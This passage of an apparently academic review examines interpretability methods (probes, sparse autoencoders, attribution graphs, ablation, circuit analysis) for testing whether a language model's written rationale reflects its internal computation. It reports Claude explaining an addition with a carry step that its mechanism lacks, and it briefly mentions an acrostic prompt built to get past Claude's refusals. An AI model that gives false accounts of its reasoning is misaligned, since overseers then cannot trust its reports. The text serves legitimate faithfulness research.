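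A probe may also detect something that merely accompanies the step. In familiar problems, a hypotenuse of 13 usually comes with legs of 5 and 12 and a perimeter of 30, so a probe for the 13 might be detecting any of these. *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (2026) describes a probe that identified valid reasoning with 89% accuracy when the reasoning and the final answer were both valid or both invalid. Its accuracy fell below 50% when invalid reasoning led to a valid answer and fooled the model. The paper attributes this to the valid answer corrupting the model's representation of the reasoning. A probe that only learned to recognise valid answers would fail in the same way, although the paper reports that including the cases that fooled the model in training did not make them separable.

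Even an accurate probe may not show which direction to change. Liu (2026), in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, studied medical questions that a model usually answered correctly but sometimes got wrong after long reasoning. A probe could distinguish these errors from others, but 29 ways of adding fixed vectors to the activations failed to correct them. Liu also found two sets of directions that classified errors about equally well but differed substantially from each other.

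However, the signal in Liu's study was weak. The probe was right 71.6% of the time, and always choosing the more common category would have been right 66.7% of the time. So it is not very surprising that using this signal failed to correct errors, and we can infer little from that failure about a clearly represented value such as a hypotenuse.

A failed probe doesn't prove that the information is absent. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) cites a study by Nadaf that covered 72 combinations of task and model. In five of them, adding a vector steered the output even though three decoding methods could not find the answer in the activations.

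### Sparse autoencoders

To train a probe, an investigator must already know what to look for. A sparse autoencoder instead learns a list of candidate features, called a dictionary, from unlabelled activations. An encoder converts each activation vector h into a longer list of feature strengths f, most of them zero, and a decoder adds up the corresponding directions to produce a reconstruction ĥ. Training minimises

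(squared distance between h and ĥ) + λ × (sum of the strengths in f)

where the second term favours explanations with few active features, and λ sets how strongly.

This can undo some of the confusion caused by superposition. In the plane, the stored sum for u and v gave two readings of 0.5. Of the combinations of u, v and w that reproduce this sum, the one with the least total strength has u and v at full strength. An ideal encoder would find that combination, but a real one has to approximate it in a single step and can miss it. No encoder could recover the three features when they all cancel out.

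The penalty also causes errors. If one feature has a true strength of 1 and λ is 0.2, the loss is lowest when the autoencoder outputs a strength of 0.9. A real autoencoder may also leave out rare or weak features, so an investigator might find no feature for the 13 even though it is in the original activations. If the investigator does find a feature that seems to represent the 13 and removes it, the model may still be able to use what remains of the 13 in the part of the activations that the autoencoder failed to reconstruct.

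Researchers have found that a feature in a small dictionary can split into several narrower ones in a larger dictionary. A feature for "the hypotenuse is 13" might become one for geometry exercises and another for navigation problems. The penalty on total feature strength encourages this splitting. Representing two features of strength 1 separately, in perpendicular directions, takes a total strength of 2, but a single feature for their combination needs only 1.41. If the two often occur together and the dictionary has room, adding a feature for the combination can reduce the loss. The number of steps an investigator finds may therefore depend partly on the size of the dictionary.

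Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026), in *How Does Chain of Thought Think?*, acknowledge that sparse autoencoders may miss distributed or entangled representations, and that some interpretable features have no causal effect. Each feature is best treated as a suggestion about where to intervene.

### Searching for the direction that matters

Distributed alignment search, which Geiger and colleagues introduced in 2023, looks for a subspace that behaves like a variable in a causal graph. It builds on interchange interventions, but swaps only the part of the activations that lies in a candidate subspace:

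h(new) = h(base) + Π(h(source) − h(base))

Here Π keeps the part of the difference that lies in the subspace and discards the rest. When the 17 from the source triangle replaces the 13 in the base triangle, the graph predicts 34, as before. The search compares the network's output with the graph's predictions over many pairs of triangles and adjusts the subspace by gradient descent, without changing the network's weights. In the two-neuron example, the search should converge to the direction (0.6, 0.8).

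Passing this test is better evidence than a successful probe, because the score depends on what the network does after the swap. The investigator still has to check the result on triangles the search did not use. The search allows only linear subspaces, which matters because an unrestricted alignment map could make almost any graph fit.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda showed in 2023 that a linear search can still give a misleading result. Suppose a model recalls perimeters from memory. One of its neurons, x, holds the hypotenuse, but no later layer reads it. Another neuron, y, is zero for every triangle, but later layers would add twice any nonzero value of y to the answer. The values of (x, y) are (13, 0) for the base triangle and (17, 0) for the source.

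Swapping only along the diagonal between x and y splits the difference of 4 evenly, which gives (15, 2). The later layers then add 4 to the stored 30, and the model answers 34. The same thing happens with every source triangle, so the model would score 100% against a graph in which it uses the hypotenuse, even though the model never uses it.

In this small example, the investigator can expose the mistake by swapping the neurons one at a time. Swapping x has no effect, and swapping y changes nothing because y is the same in both runs. In a network with thousands of dimensions, many more such combinations are possible. Wu, Geiger and colleagues replied in 2024 that the effect reflects how distributed representations work, and that patching can still reveal real structure. The two points are compatible, but an investigator should confirm that the direction the search finds also carries the effect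 in normal runs.

### Evidence for spread and for discrete states

Chen and colleagues looked for useful features in two Pythia models, with 70 million and 2.8 billion weights. They gave each model school arithmetic problems both alone and after three worked solutions. They used sparse autoencoders to move features from the run with worked solutions into the run without them, and measured the change in the probability of the correct answer.

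In the larger model, moving features from one run to the other made the correct answer more likely. Features chosen at random often helped more than those that differed most between the runs. Chen and colleagues concluded that the useful information was spread widely over moderately active features. In the smaller model, moving features had no reliable benefit.

This is weak evidence about the steps of a rationale because the activations came from an early layer at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning. They could reflect the worked examples, but not a value the model wrote later, such as the 13.

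The result with random features is also hard to interpret. The paper describes them in one place as drawn from the full dictionary, which had at least 10,240 features in the larger model, and in another as drawn from the features that the worked solutions activated. If they came from the full dictionary, most of a small random sample would probably be inactive in both runs, and some of the improvement might have come from passing the activations through the autoencoder.

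*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes an experiment that copied the activations at one token and layer of a chain of thought into a run in which the model had to answer directly. This recovered the answer for 17% of the states tested in Llama 3.1 8B and 28% in Qwen 2.5 7B, so a single position sometimes holds enough information to produce the answer, though most do not. The copied activations may already contain the finished answer, so a successful transfer doesn't necessarily reveal an intermediate step.

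*Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2025) provides clearer evidence for discrete steps. A finite state automaton has a fixed set of states and a rule that determines the next state from the current one and the next input. The A5 task, which involves tracking rearrangements like those of the five cups, can be described as an automaton with 60 states. The current state and the next rearrangement can combine in 3,600 ways, and 60 of these combinations lead to each state. Zhang and colleagues trained GPT-2-type transformers to write the current state after every rearrangement.

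Zhang and colleagues patched activations between runs and traced the choice of the next state mainly to feed-forward neurons in the late layers. Individual neurons there tended to respond to combinations that led to the same state. The researchers could match 90.0% of the neurons in the last layer to a particular state, and 79.6% in the layer before it.

They also compared the sets of neurons that two prompts activated:

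overlap = neurons active for both prompts / neurons active for at least one

If a network contains separate states, the overlap should be near 1 for prompts that lead to the same state and near 0 for prompts that lead to different ones. The average score was 0.991, where 1 means perfect agreement with this pattern.

The model relied on the state it had just written. Errors in earlier states made almost no difference, but when the experimenters put a false state in the most recent position, the model gave the correct next state only about 1.7% of the time, as expected if it works from the written state. Training on chains that included such errors raised accuracy to 89.6%. Probes suggested that the retrained model had often recovered the correct next state by its final layer, so it no longer depended entirely on the most recent entry.

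Some separation between states is expected in these neurons because they were close to the output, where the model had to select one of 60 tokens. But the network could have separated the states with overlapping patterns, and it mostly used distinct groups of neurons instead. Each pass computed one transition and the written text carried the state to the next pass, so the chain of steps ran through both the activations and the text.

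The models did not learn a fully general procedure. One trained on lists of up to 20 rearrangements was right on 98% of lists of 21, 53% of lists of 23 and none of the lists of 30. An LSTM, a different kind of network, was perfect at all these lengths.

Superposition may help explain why the states were so easy to find. A transformer trained only to track 60 states has ample room for them and must distinguish them on every input. A general language model has to represent far more features, most of which matter only occasionally. The small model shows that transformers can learn discrete steps, but the hypotenuse of one triangle probably won't be as easy to isolate in gpt-oss-120b.

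### Forcing a network to use fewer connections

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, presented at ICML 2026, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether forcing most of a transformer's weights to be zero during training would make its computations easier to locate. They trained the models on computer code. Each neuron had only a few connections, which made it harder to spread a computation over many neurons. For each of several simple tasks, they then removed every part of the model that the task did not need.

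One task was to close a quotation with the same type of mark that opened it. In the circuit that remained, one neuron detected quotation marks and another distinguished single from double ones. An attention head used the first neuron's output to find the opening mark and the second's to copy its type to the end. A person can follow these steps from neuron to neuron.

Extensive spreading therefore depends at least partly on how developers train a transformer, and is not an inevitable result of the architecture. But reducing the number of nonzero weights also made the models less capable. Larger models improved this trade-off, though Gao and colleagues had difficulty keeping circuits understandable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, a small fraction of the number that gpt-oss-120b uses for each token.

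Finding a neuron that calculates a hypotenuse in a sparse model would not show that a dense model does the same, because the two may have learned different methods. Gao and colleagues report preliminary work on using sparse models to explain existing dense ones. Until such methods work on large models, someone checking a rationale from gpt-oss-120b still has to look for the hypotenuse, 13, in that model's activations.

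## Tracing the route when several routes run at once

An investigator who has found the hypotenuse of 13 in a model's activations still has to find out what the model did with it by tracing information from the question through the layers to the final "30". One way is ablation, which means removing or neutralising a component to see whether the answer changes. Another is to draw an attribution graph, which shows which features contributed to which others on one prompt. Both methods often reveal several routes to the same answer.

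### How an attribution graph works

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, in *Circuit Tracing*, introduced the method, and Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used it on Claude 3.5 Haiku. They trained a replacement model, in which 30 million sparse features stand in for the neurons of the feed-forward layers. For each prompt, they copied the attention patterns from the original model and added error terms to cover whatever the features failed to reproduce. With attention fixed, the contributions to a feature simply add up. Leaving out constants,

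input to feature t = Σ (strength of feature s × weight from s to t) + errors

where the sum runs over the earlier features s. If a feature for Dallas has a strength of 2 and its weight to a feature for Texas is 1.5, it contributes 3. The researchers worked backwards from the answer in this way, dropped the features and connections that contributed little, and grouped related features by hand. Any path that remains between the question and the answer is a candidate route.

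The graph shows only a candidate mechanism, because it describes the replacement model and some of its indirect connections may not exist in the original. Lindsey and colleagues therefore tested their graphs by inhibiting or injecting features in Claude itself. Nobody can interpret the graph's error terms, and because the attention patterns are copied from the original model, the graph doesn't show why a head drew information from one word and not another. The researchers estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The cases they published are successes, and even those capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms, so a graph with two routes doesn't rule out a third.

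### The capital of the state containing Dallas

After the words "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", Claude 3.5 Haiku gives "Austin" a probability of 98%. It could reach this answer in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin, or it could have learned to associate Dallas and "capital" with Austin directly.

Lindsey and colleagues found both an indirect and a direct route from Dallas to "Austin". In their graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, and the word "capital" activates features that promote naming a capital city. Together, the Texas and capital features raise the score of "Austin". The graph also connects Dallas to the features that promote "Austin" without going through Texas.

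The researchers tested the stepwise route by inhibiting the Texas features and injecting features for another place. They had found these replacement features with a similar prompt.

| Features injected in place of Texas | Strength, relative to normal | Model's top answer | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | 2 times | Sacramento | 97% |
| Georgia | 2 times | Atlanta | 78% |
| British Columbia | 8 times | Victoria | 92% |
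| China | 8 times | Beijing | 66% |
| Byzantine Empire | 8 times | Constantinople | 93% |

A direct association between Dallas and Austin could not produce any of these answers, so the model must be able to use the features for the state to find the capital. But the researchers injected features at twice their normal strength or more, and set the Texas features to minus twice their original value. The experiment shows that the stepwise route can control the answer, but not how much of the original 98% came from that route and how much from the direct association.

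Both routes start at Dallas. When the researchers inhibited the Dallas features, the model's top answers became Albany, at 34%, and Sacramento, at 33%. The model had lost the information about which state was meant, but its features for naming a capital still worked.

If the model had written "Dallas is in Texas, and the capital of Texas is Austin", both steps would have matched something inside it, but the rationale would still have left out the direct association.

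### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

Lindsey and colleagues also traced how the model adds 36 and 59. One route estimated the size of the sum. A feature for adding a number near 57 fed into a feature for adding a number near 36 to one near 60, which fed into a feature for sums near 92. Another route found the last digit. Features for numbers ending in 9 fed into a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9, which fed into a feature for sums ending in 5.

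Both routes raised the score of 95. Of the numbers ending in 5, 95 is the closest to 92 (3 away, compared with 7 for 85 and 13 for 105), so a rough size and an exact last digit are enough to determine the answer.

Each of these routes supplies only part of the answer. With just the rough size, the model would have to choose among several numbers in the nineties, and with just the last digit, among all the numbers that end in 5. In the Dallas example, by contrast, each route points to the whole answer by itself.

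The researchers then asked the model how it had got 95. It replied that it had added the ones to make 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. The model had learned to explain sums separately from how it learned to do them. The researchers drew a new graph for this conversation and found the same features as before.

Part of the explanation fits the graph, because the model did combine the 6 and the 9 to get a final 5. But the graph contains no carrying step, and the explanation leaves out the estimate. Barez and colleagues call this case incomplete and describe such accounts as "lossy, not false". That seems too generous, because if the graph is right, the model didn't carry a 1 and that part of the explanation is false. The model also wrote this explanation after its answer, so the case is weaker evidence about chains of thought, where the model can still use what it has written.

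Claude uses the same last-digit feature outside sums. The feature helped the model predict 1995 as the year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. When the researchers replaced it with a feature for adding two numbers that both end in 9, the model predicted 1998. Suppressing the original feature had only a weak direct effect on the output, but it changed the prediction indirectly, through later features for the sum. Measuring only direct effects would therefore have underestimated the feature's influence.

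Another prompt asked for (4 + 5) × 3, written as a line of code. The features for 4 + 5 fed later features that used the sum, 9, to reach 27. The 9 was an intermediate value, as 13 is supposed to be in the triangle rationale, and the model used it without writing it down. But the features for 4 + 5 also pushed the model towards giving 9 as its final answer, and other features that recognised the type of expression had to outweigh that push.

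### Arithmetic from many small rules

The two routes in the addition graph are groups of features that the researchers assembled by hand. Nikankin and colleagues had proposed a more fragmented account in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024). They argued that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", meaning many simple rules that each respond to a pattern in the numbers.

An invented example shows how this could work for 36 + 59. Suppose that four rules each add 1 to the score of every number that fits them:

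- the sum is between 90 and 99
- the sum ends in 5
- the sum is odd
- the sum is divisible by 5

The number 95 scores 4, and its closest rivals, such as 85, score 3. If an investigator removes any one of the last three rules, 95 still wins, but removing the first leaves it tied with every other number that ends in 5. Each rule contributes to the answer, but the rules apply in no particular order, so there is no sequence for a step-by-step rationale to match.

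In 2025, Kantamneni and Tegmark proposed another mechanism, in which models add numbers using trigonometry. If the ten digits are spaced 36 degrees apart around a circle, the 6 is at 216 degrees and the 9 at 324. Adding the angles gives 540 degrees, which is one full turn plus 180, the position of the 5. This method also finds the last digit of the sum without carrying.

A method that ignores order should fail when order matters, and sometimes it does. Pan and colleagues' survey describes 2025 work by Lin and colleagues, who found that models that did arithmetic silently often treated operations as if they could be done in any order. The models could handle problems in a fixed format, but their performance collapsed when the premises came in random order. This mistake would not affect the perimeter, since 5 + 12 + 13 gives the same sum in any order, so a correct answer would not reveal it.

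Separate routes can also produce a word when no feature represents the whole word. In a prompt designed to get round Claude's refusals, the user asked it to join the first letters of "Babies Outlive Mustard Block", which spell "BOMB". Lindsey and colleagues found a separate route for each letter and no point before the output where the model combined the letters. The model had about a 10% chance of writing something like "BOMBO" instead. If it had explained that it found the word and then wrote it, the explanation would have included a step that is missing from the graph.

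### Several routes to each written step

In these examples, the model answered without written working. Dutta, Singh and colleagues (2024) studied what happens inside Llama-2 7B while it writes a chain of thought, in *How to think step-by-step*. They used questions about invented creatures. The model can't have memorised facts about these creatures, so it has to work from the prompt. One question states that all tumpuses are bright, every lempus is a tumpus and Max is a lempus, then asks whether Max is bright.

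After six worked examples, the model wrote five short sentences, from "Max is a lempus" to "Max is bright". The researchers divided this task into ten subtasks. In some, the model chose the next statement to use, in others it copied from the question, and in others it inferred something new, such as "Max is a tumpus".

The researchers scored the importance of the model's 1,024 attention heads with methods that included activation patching. They then neutralised heads by replacing their outputs with averages from other prompts, because setting the outputs to zero disrupted the model too much. Depending on the subtask, they could neutralise 475 to 663 heads and keep 88% to 100% of the original accuracy. The three kinds of subtask didn't have separate circuits, since heads chosen for their part in inference also worked for deciding and copying.

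To find out which of the remaining heads produced each answer, Dutta and colleagues converted every head's output into token scores. Several heads favoured the correct word at the same time. The researchers call these answer-writing heads, and they traced each one back to the words it had drawn on and to the earlier heads that had supplied information at those words.

Suppose the model has written "Max is lempus. Lempuses are tumpuses. Max is" and the next word should be "tumpus". That word is in both the question and the sentence the model has just written. Some heads took it from the question and others from the model's own output. The balance varied between subtasks, and the inference steps relied more on the model's output than the copying steps did. A few heads took the right word from the worked examples, where it had a different role, so they supported the correct answer without using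 the facts of the current problem. The number of these heads fell as the chain went on.

The researchers also found that the model's processing changed at the 16th of its 32 layers. All the answer-writing heads were in that layer or later ones. Heads before it mostly reflected word associations from training, while many heads after it followed the statements in the prompt. Only a nonlinear probe could detect whether two creatures were related, and it worked best around layers 10 to 15. So the first half of the network mainly moved information between related words, and the second half used several heads at once to turn that information into an answer.

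The evidence for parallel routes comes from observing these heads and tracing their inputs. Dutta and colleagues chose not to measure each answer-writing head's importance by switching it off, because other heads might have taken over. They conclude that the routes implement different algorithms, but two heads could also perform the same copying operation on different parts of the text. They didn't study the feed-forward layers, and the model is from 2023. The study still makes it plausible that a single written step can depend on both the question and earlier steps. The 30 in step 6 of the triangle rationale, for example, could depend partly on the written 13 and partly on the legs in the question.

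### Two arithmetic examples that are not measurements

Barez and colleagues cite this study just before giving the example of 24 ÷ 3, which a model might solve by three routes at once. The example only illustrates the idea. Dutta and colleagues tested no arithmetic, the two papers cited for the example have titles about addition, not division, and Barez and colleagues say only that the heads are "potentially" using these routes.

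Barez and colleagues' √144 example is less clear, but it is safer to treat it as an illustration too. Its three routes are also hypothetical: a model might recall that 12 × 12 = 144, apply a method for square roots and match the problem to similar ones from training. But Barez and colleagues then report that when Lanham and colleagues deleted the step "144 = 12 × 12" from a rationale, the model still answered 12. They word this as a measurement but don't say which model was tested or how many times. The closest of the four edits by Lanham and colleagues described earlier is truncation, which removes the step and everything after it.

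### When removing a route changes nothing

Redundant routes are a problem for ablation even in a simple case. Suppose routes A and B each add 3 to the score of the right answer, and a rival answer has a score of 2. The probabilities below assume there are no other candidates.

| Routes left in place | Score of the right answer | Score of the rival | Probability of the right answer | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
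| A and B | 6 | 2 | 98% | Right answer |
| B only | 3 | 2 | 73% | Right answer |
| A only | 3 | 2 | 73% | Right answer |
| Neither | 0 | 2 | 12% | Rival |

Removing either A or B alone doesn't change the output. An investigator who tests them one at a time and records only the output will therefore report that neither matters, although together they are the entire reason for the right answer. Recording the scores is better because each removal then shows a loss of 3, and the probability falls from 98% to 73%.

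Next-token training favors keeping both routes because a second route can lower the loss even when the first already gives the right answer. The right answer adds 0.31 nats to the loss with one route and 0.02 with both.

Competing routes of this kind occur in real models. Lindsey and colleagues described to Claude a pregnant patient with high blood pressure and pain in the upper right abdomen, and had it suggest one more symptom to ask about. It suggested visual disturbances, a sign of pre-eclampsia. Features for gallbladder and bile duct disorders were also active but had less influence. When the researchers inhibited the pre-eclampsia features, the model suggested asking about decreased appetite, which fits a gallbladder or bile duct disorder.

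The strength of the intervention also matters. Lindsey and colleagues inhibited features by setting them to a negative multiple of their original value. If an investigator sets route A to minus twice its usual contribution, the right answer gets −6 + 3 = −3 and scores below its rival. This can reveal a route that simple removal would miss, but it can also make A look indispensable when B alone would have been enough.

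### Self-repair

In the table, B contributes 3 whether or not A is there, but in a real network, removing one component can change what the later ones do. McGrath and colleagues named this the hydra effect in 2023. Dutta and colleagues summarize that finding as showing that other parts of the network can compensate when an investigator ablates an attention layer. Wang and colleagues had also found backup circuits in GPT-2 that take over when the main circuit fails.

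"Self-repair" is a slightly misleading name, because the weights stay the same and no part of the network has to detect the damage. The later layers receive a different vector and compute a different result. A head that adds little when the answer is already well supported may add more when that support is missing.

Some of the compensation comes from the rescaling between layers. Suppose two components add vectors of length 3 and 4 at right angles, so their sum has length 5. Rescaling the sum to length 1 reduces the 4 to 0.8. If the investigator removes the 3, the same rescaling reduces the 4 to 1 instead, so its contribution grows by a quarter only because the other vector is missing. Rushing and Nanda identified rescaling as one source of self-repair in 2024.

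Self-repair can make even the scores misleading. Suppose B increases its contribution from 3 to 5 when A is missing. The score of the right answer then falls from 6 to 5, so A seems to have contributed 1 when it contributed 3. If B's contribution rose to 6 instead, A would seem to have contributed nothing.

### Removing routes together

Joint ablation addresses this by removing the suspected routes one at a time and then together. If A and B each compensate for the other as just described, removing either one lowers the score by 1 point, but removing both lowers it by 6. If the two were independent, removing both would lower it by only 2. The extra 4-point drop is a sign that the routes compensate for each other.

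When routes complement each other, however, single ablations work well. In the addition example, losing either the rough size or the last digit could make the answer wrong, so removing both might do little further harm.

Researchers can't test every combination of components. Llama-2 7B has 1,024 attention heads, which form 523,776 pairs and more than 178 million groups of three, so researchers need an attribution graph or a similar trace to narrow down which components to remove together. They also need a control, such as removing the same number of other heads, because removing that many may make the model fail whichever heads they are.

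A swap can separate two routes without removing either. Suppose a model both calculates the perimeter of the 5, 12, 13 triangle and recalls it, and each route adds 3 to the score for the answer 30. If the investigator replaces the hypotenuse with 17, the calculation supports 34 while the memory still supports 30. Each answer now has a score of 3, and a slightly stronger memory would keep the output at 30. Someone who looked only at the output would then conclude that the model hadn't used the hypotenuse, even though the rise in the score for 34 from 0 to 3 shows that it had.

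### Ordered stages across the layers

A transformer can run several routes in parallel and still take some steps in order, and there is good evidence that it does. In the findings described in the first section, early layers identify the intermediate item in a two-step question, such as Texas in the Dallas example, and later layers use it. Pan and colleagues report that many wrong answers arose because the model identified the item too late. Information only moves up through the layers, so a model that identifies Texas near the top has few layers left to find the capital.

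Biran and colleagues (2024) tested this by back-patching, which copies activations from a later layer into an earlier one and reruns the network from there. This corrected some of the errors. If the model had relied only on a direct association, giving it the intermediate item earlier should not have helped. The result is better evidence for an internal step than detecting Texas in the activations with a probe.

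Pan and colleagues describe similar findings for other tasks. When an instruction combines several subtasks, models carry them out at different depths. Brinkmann and colleagues trained a small transformer to find paths through a tree, and it learned to work backwards from the goal, one level per layer. It also followed several parts of the path in parallel and used a rule of thumb when the path was too long.

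Other studies in the survey limit what we can conclude from this evidence. Llama-2 models reliably recalled the intermediate item but often failed to use it for the second step. When researchers removed questions that models could answer through a direct association, performance fell by nearly a factor of three. So neither a two-part question nor the presence of the intermediate item is enough to show that a model took the steps in its rationale. The survey's evidence also comes largely from short factual questions and small trained models, which are far simpler than current systems and their long rationales.

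### Can a rationale describe more than one route?

A sequence of words can describe things that happen at the same time, as a recipe does when it tells the cook to make the sauce while the pasta boils. In the same way, "The sum is a little over 90 and has to end in 5, so it is 95" describes both routes in the addition graph and how they combine. Barez and colleagues' argument that a sequential narrative "can capture at most one of many simultaneous causal pathways" is therefore wrong if taken literally.

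Their own definition of faithfulness also requires a rationale to include all the important pathways, which would be impossible if a rationale could never include more than one. Elsewhere they make the more defensible claim that models "often" write a single narrative to justify an answer, a behavior that developers might be able to change.

A better objection is that a model might reach 95 through hundreds of small rules, too many for a readable rationale to list. But a causal abstraction can merge many components into one, as Lindsey and colleagues did when they grouped features into a route for size and a route for the last digit. A rationale could group the rules in the same way without being false.

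Getting the model to write such an account may be harder. The passes that produce an explanation would need information about which routes produced the answer, and training to predict existing text doesn't reward the model for passing that information on. Claude described carrying the one even though it had just used the two other routes.

A model that used both routes for the triangle could write, "This is the familiar 5, 12, 13 triangle, with a perimeter of 30, and adding the sides gives the same result." That would add one sentence to the usual rationale. To check whether the model did use both routes, an investigator would have to remove the memory alone, then the calculation alone, and then both together.

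## When different accounts pass the same test

Even if these removals all suggest that the model computes the hypotenuse and adds it to the legs, a different account may fit the evidence equally well.

The XOR ("exclusive or") function shows how this can happen. It outputs 1 if exactly one of its two inputs, A and B, is 1. One program for it computes p, which is 1 if at least one input is 1, and q, which is 1 if both are. It then outputs 1 if p is 1 and q is 0. Another program computes r, which is 1 if only A is 1, and s, which is 1 if only B is 1. It then outputs 1 if either r or s is 1.

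| A | B | p (at least one) | q (both) | r (only A) | s (only B) | Output of both programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The programs give the same outputs, but replacing an intermediate value can distinguish them. If we run both programs with A and B set to 1, and then copy in one intermediate value from a run with both inputs at 0, replacing q changes the output to 1, while replacing r or s leaves it at 0. This works because the programs' variables have names. In a trained network, the investigator has to decide which neurons stand for q or r, and both accounts can pass the test because of that freedom.

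### Counting the accounts of a tiny network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR. The network was small enough for them to run every possible circuit with the rest of the network removed. They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly.

They then interpreted each circuit by assigning every neuron a logic gate consistent with the activations. Each circuit had 535.8 valid interpretations on average, for a total of about 45,500.

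So many accounts pass the test because a neuron's activation can take a range of values, while a gate's output is 0 or 1, so the investigator has to choose a threshold. Suppose a neuron's activation is 0.1 when both inputs are 0, 0.5 when one is 1, and 0.9 when both are 1. With a threshold of 0.3, the neuron computes "at least one", and with a threshold of 0.7, it computes "both". Each choice changes which gates can describe the later neurons, so the number of possible accounts multiplies.

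The researchers also worked in the other direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR and searching for neurons that could represent their intermediate values. They found 159 alignments with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, including some for each algorithm.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of valid accounts rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it started from algorithms. Training one network to compute several gates at once reduced the number, but only up to four gates.

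These totals exaggerate the disagreement. A circuit with one unnecessary connection counts as a separate circuit, and the same algorithm in different neurons counts as a conflicting account. XOR also has only four input combinations, so testing them all rules out very little. But it is a real problem that two different algorithms got perfect scores, because the swaps were supposed to tell such algorithms apart.

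### Interchangeable neurons in language models

Nobody can list every circuit in a language model, but an investigator can test every subset of a small group of neurons. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, did this with groups of 12, which have 4,096 subsets. Yavuz used two-step questions, including a riddle about *The Lion King* with Simba as the intermediate item and Scar as the answer.

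For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from a run on the first step alone. This made the model prefer the intermediate item to the answer on 28 of 32 question-and-model pairs, across three models of 1 to 1.7 billion weights. Replacing 12 random neurons never did. Often only a few of the selected neurons were needed. For 17 of those 28 pairs, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change the model's preference. An investigator who found only one of these subsets might wrongly report that the model represented the intermediate item only there. But activations from unrelated questions also weakened the correct answer, so part of the effect was general disruption.

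*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that several circuits with little overlap can reproduce the same behaviour, and traces this to superposition. The argument relies on different sets of components contributing nearly the same total. Suppose four components add 1, 2, 3 and 4 to the score of the right answer, and any total above 4.5 beats the other answers. The components that add 1 and 4 are enough, and so are the ones that add 2 and 3. The intact model uses all four, so neither pair is the whole mechanism. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports evidence that different circuits can reproduce the same behaviour in models with up to 1.4 billion weights.

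A circuit can also matter to a task without being specific to it. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) compared circuits across six tasks and five models. When the circuits consisted of whole attention heads and feed-forward blocks, removing a task's own circuit reduced accuracy about as much as removing another task's. Circuits of individual neurons were more specific but much less consistent within a task.

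### When the alignment does the calculation

Investigators have the most freedom in choosing the alignment, which specifies how to read the hypotenuse from the activations. Distributed alignment search allows only linear subspaces. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if the alignment can be any reversible function, then under certain assumptions any network that solves a task can be matched perfectly to any algorithm for that task. The most important assumptions are that every layer keeps all the information about the input and that some pattern of activations in each layer can produce each possible output.

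To see how this works, suppose a model recalls the perimeters of triangles and never calculates a hypotenuse:

1. The activations for the base triangle still identify its legs, 5 and 12, and those for the source triangle identify 8 and 15.
2. The alignment rewrites each set of activations as a new list of numbers. It calculates one of them from the legs, giving 13 for the base and 17 for the source.
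3. The investigator replaces the 13 in the base list with 17.
4. The alignment converts the altered list back into activations. No real triangle produces this list, so the alignment is free to convert it into activations that make the later layers answer 34.

The model now passes the test for using the hypotenuse, but the alignment did the calculation.

Sutter and colleagues showed that such alignments can be learned in practice. They tested Pythia language models on sentences in which one of two named people gives something to the other, and the models had to name the recipient. The algorithm had one intermediate variable, which recorded the order of the names. With a small reversible neural network as the alignment, they reached an interchange intervention accuracy of 100% on untrained models with random weights.

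Flexible alignments can also hide where a network represents something. In a network trained on a version of the matching-pairs task described earlier, linear alignments suggested that the intermediate values became much harder to find in the third layer. With the flexible alignment, that difference between layers disappeared.

Linear alignments followed the language model's ability more closely, and approached a perfect score only once the model was fully trained. But they sometimes scored higher than the model's accuracy, so they may also have learned part of the task. The flexible alignment failed when the test sentences used names not in its training data. This suggests it had memorised how to produce the right outputs instead of finding a variable the model used.

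### Removing everything outside the circuit

Testing a circuit by itself causes another problem, because its components normally receive signals from the rest of the network. The usual test has four steps:

1. The investigator keeps the circuit's components and connections.
2. The investigator replaces the signals on all other connections with activations from another prompt, with averages or with zeros.
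3. The circuit's components compute with a mixture of their normal inputs and these replacements.
4. The investigator compares the output with the intact model's.

Step 3 introduces the distortion. Suppose a neuron in the circuit computes max(0, x + y − 5), where x comes from inside the circuit and y from outside. In the intact model, x is 4 and y is 3, so the neuron outputs 2. If the investigator sets y to zero, the neuron outputs 0. Its weights haven't changed, but it no longer contributes. Another circuit might score better simply because its neurons don't depend on y.

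Yavuz tested Qwen3-0.6B on two-option questions about capital cities. Setting 12 neurons to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, but replacing their activations with those from other capital questions had almost no effect. The activations were nearly the same for every question, so they probably supplied a constant background signal instead of information about a particular capital. Someone who only set the neurons to zero could easily have concluded that they stored the answer.

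Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, call this change in conditions context distortion. They tested whether it could lead investigators to choose the wrong circuit. They used four automated methods to find circuits for four tasks in pretrained language models, and compared pairs of circuits of the same size found by the same method. They scored each circuit with a standard measure of how closely its output probabilities matched the intact model's. They also tested each circuit's behaviour on separate prompts, measuring how often it gave the same answer as the intact model on three tasks and how often it answered correctly on the fourth.

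The table shows how often the circuit with worse behaviour had the better score, and the average difference in behaviour in those cases.

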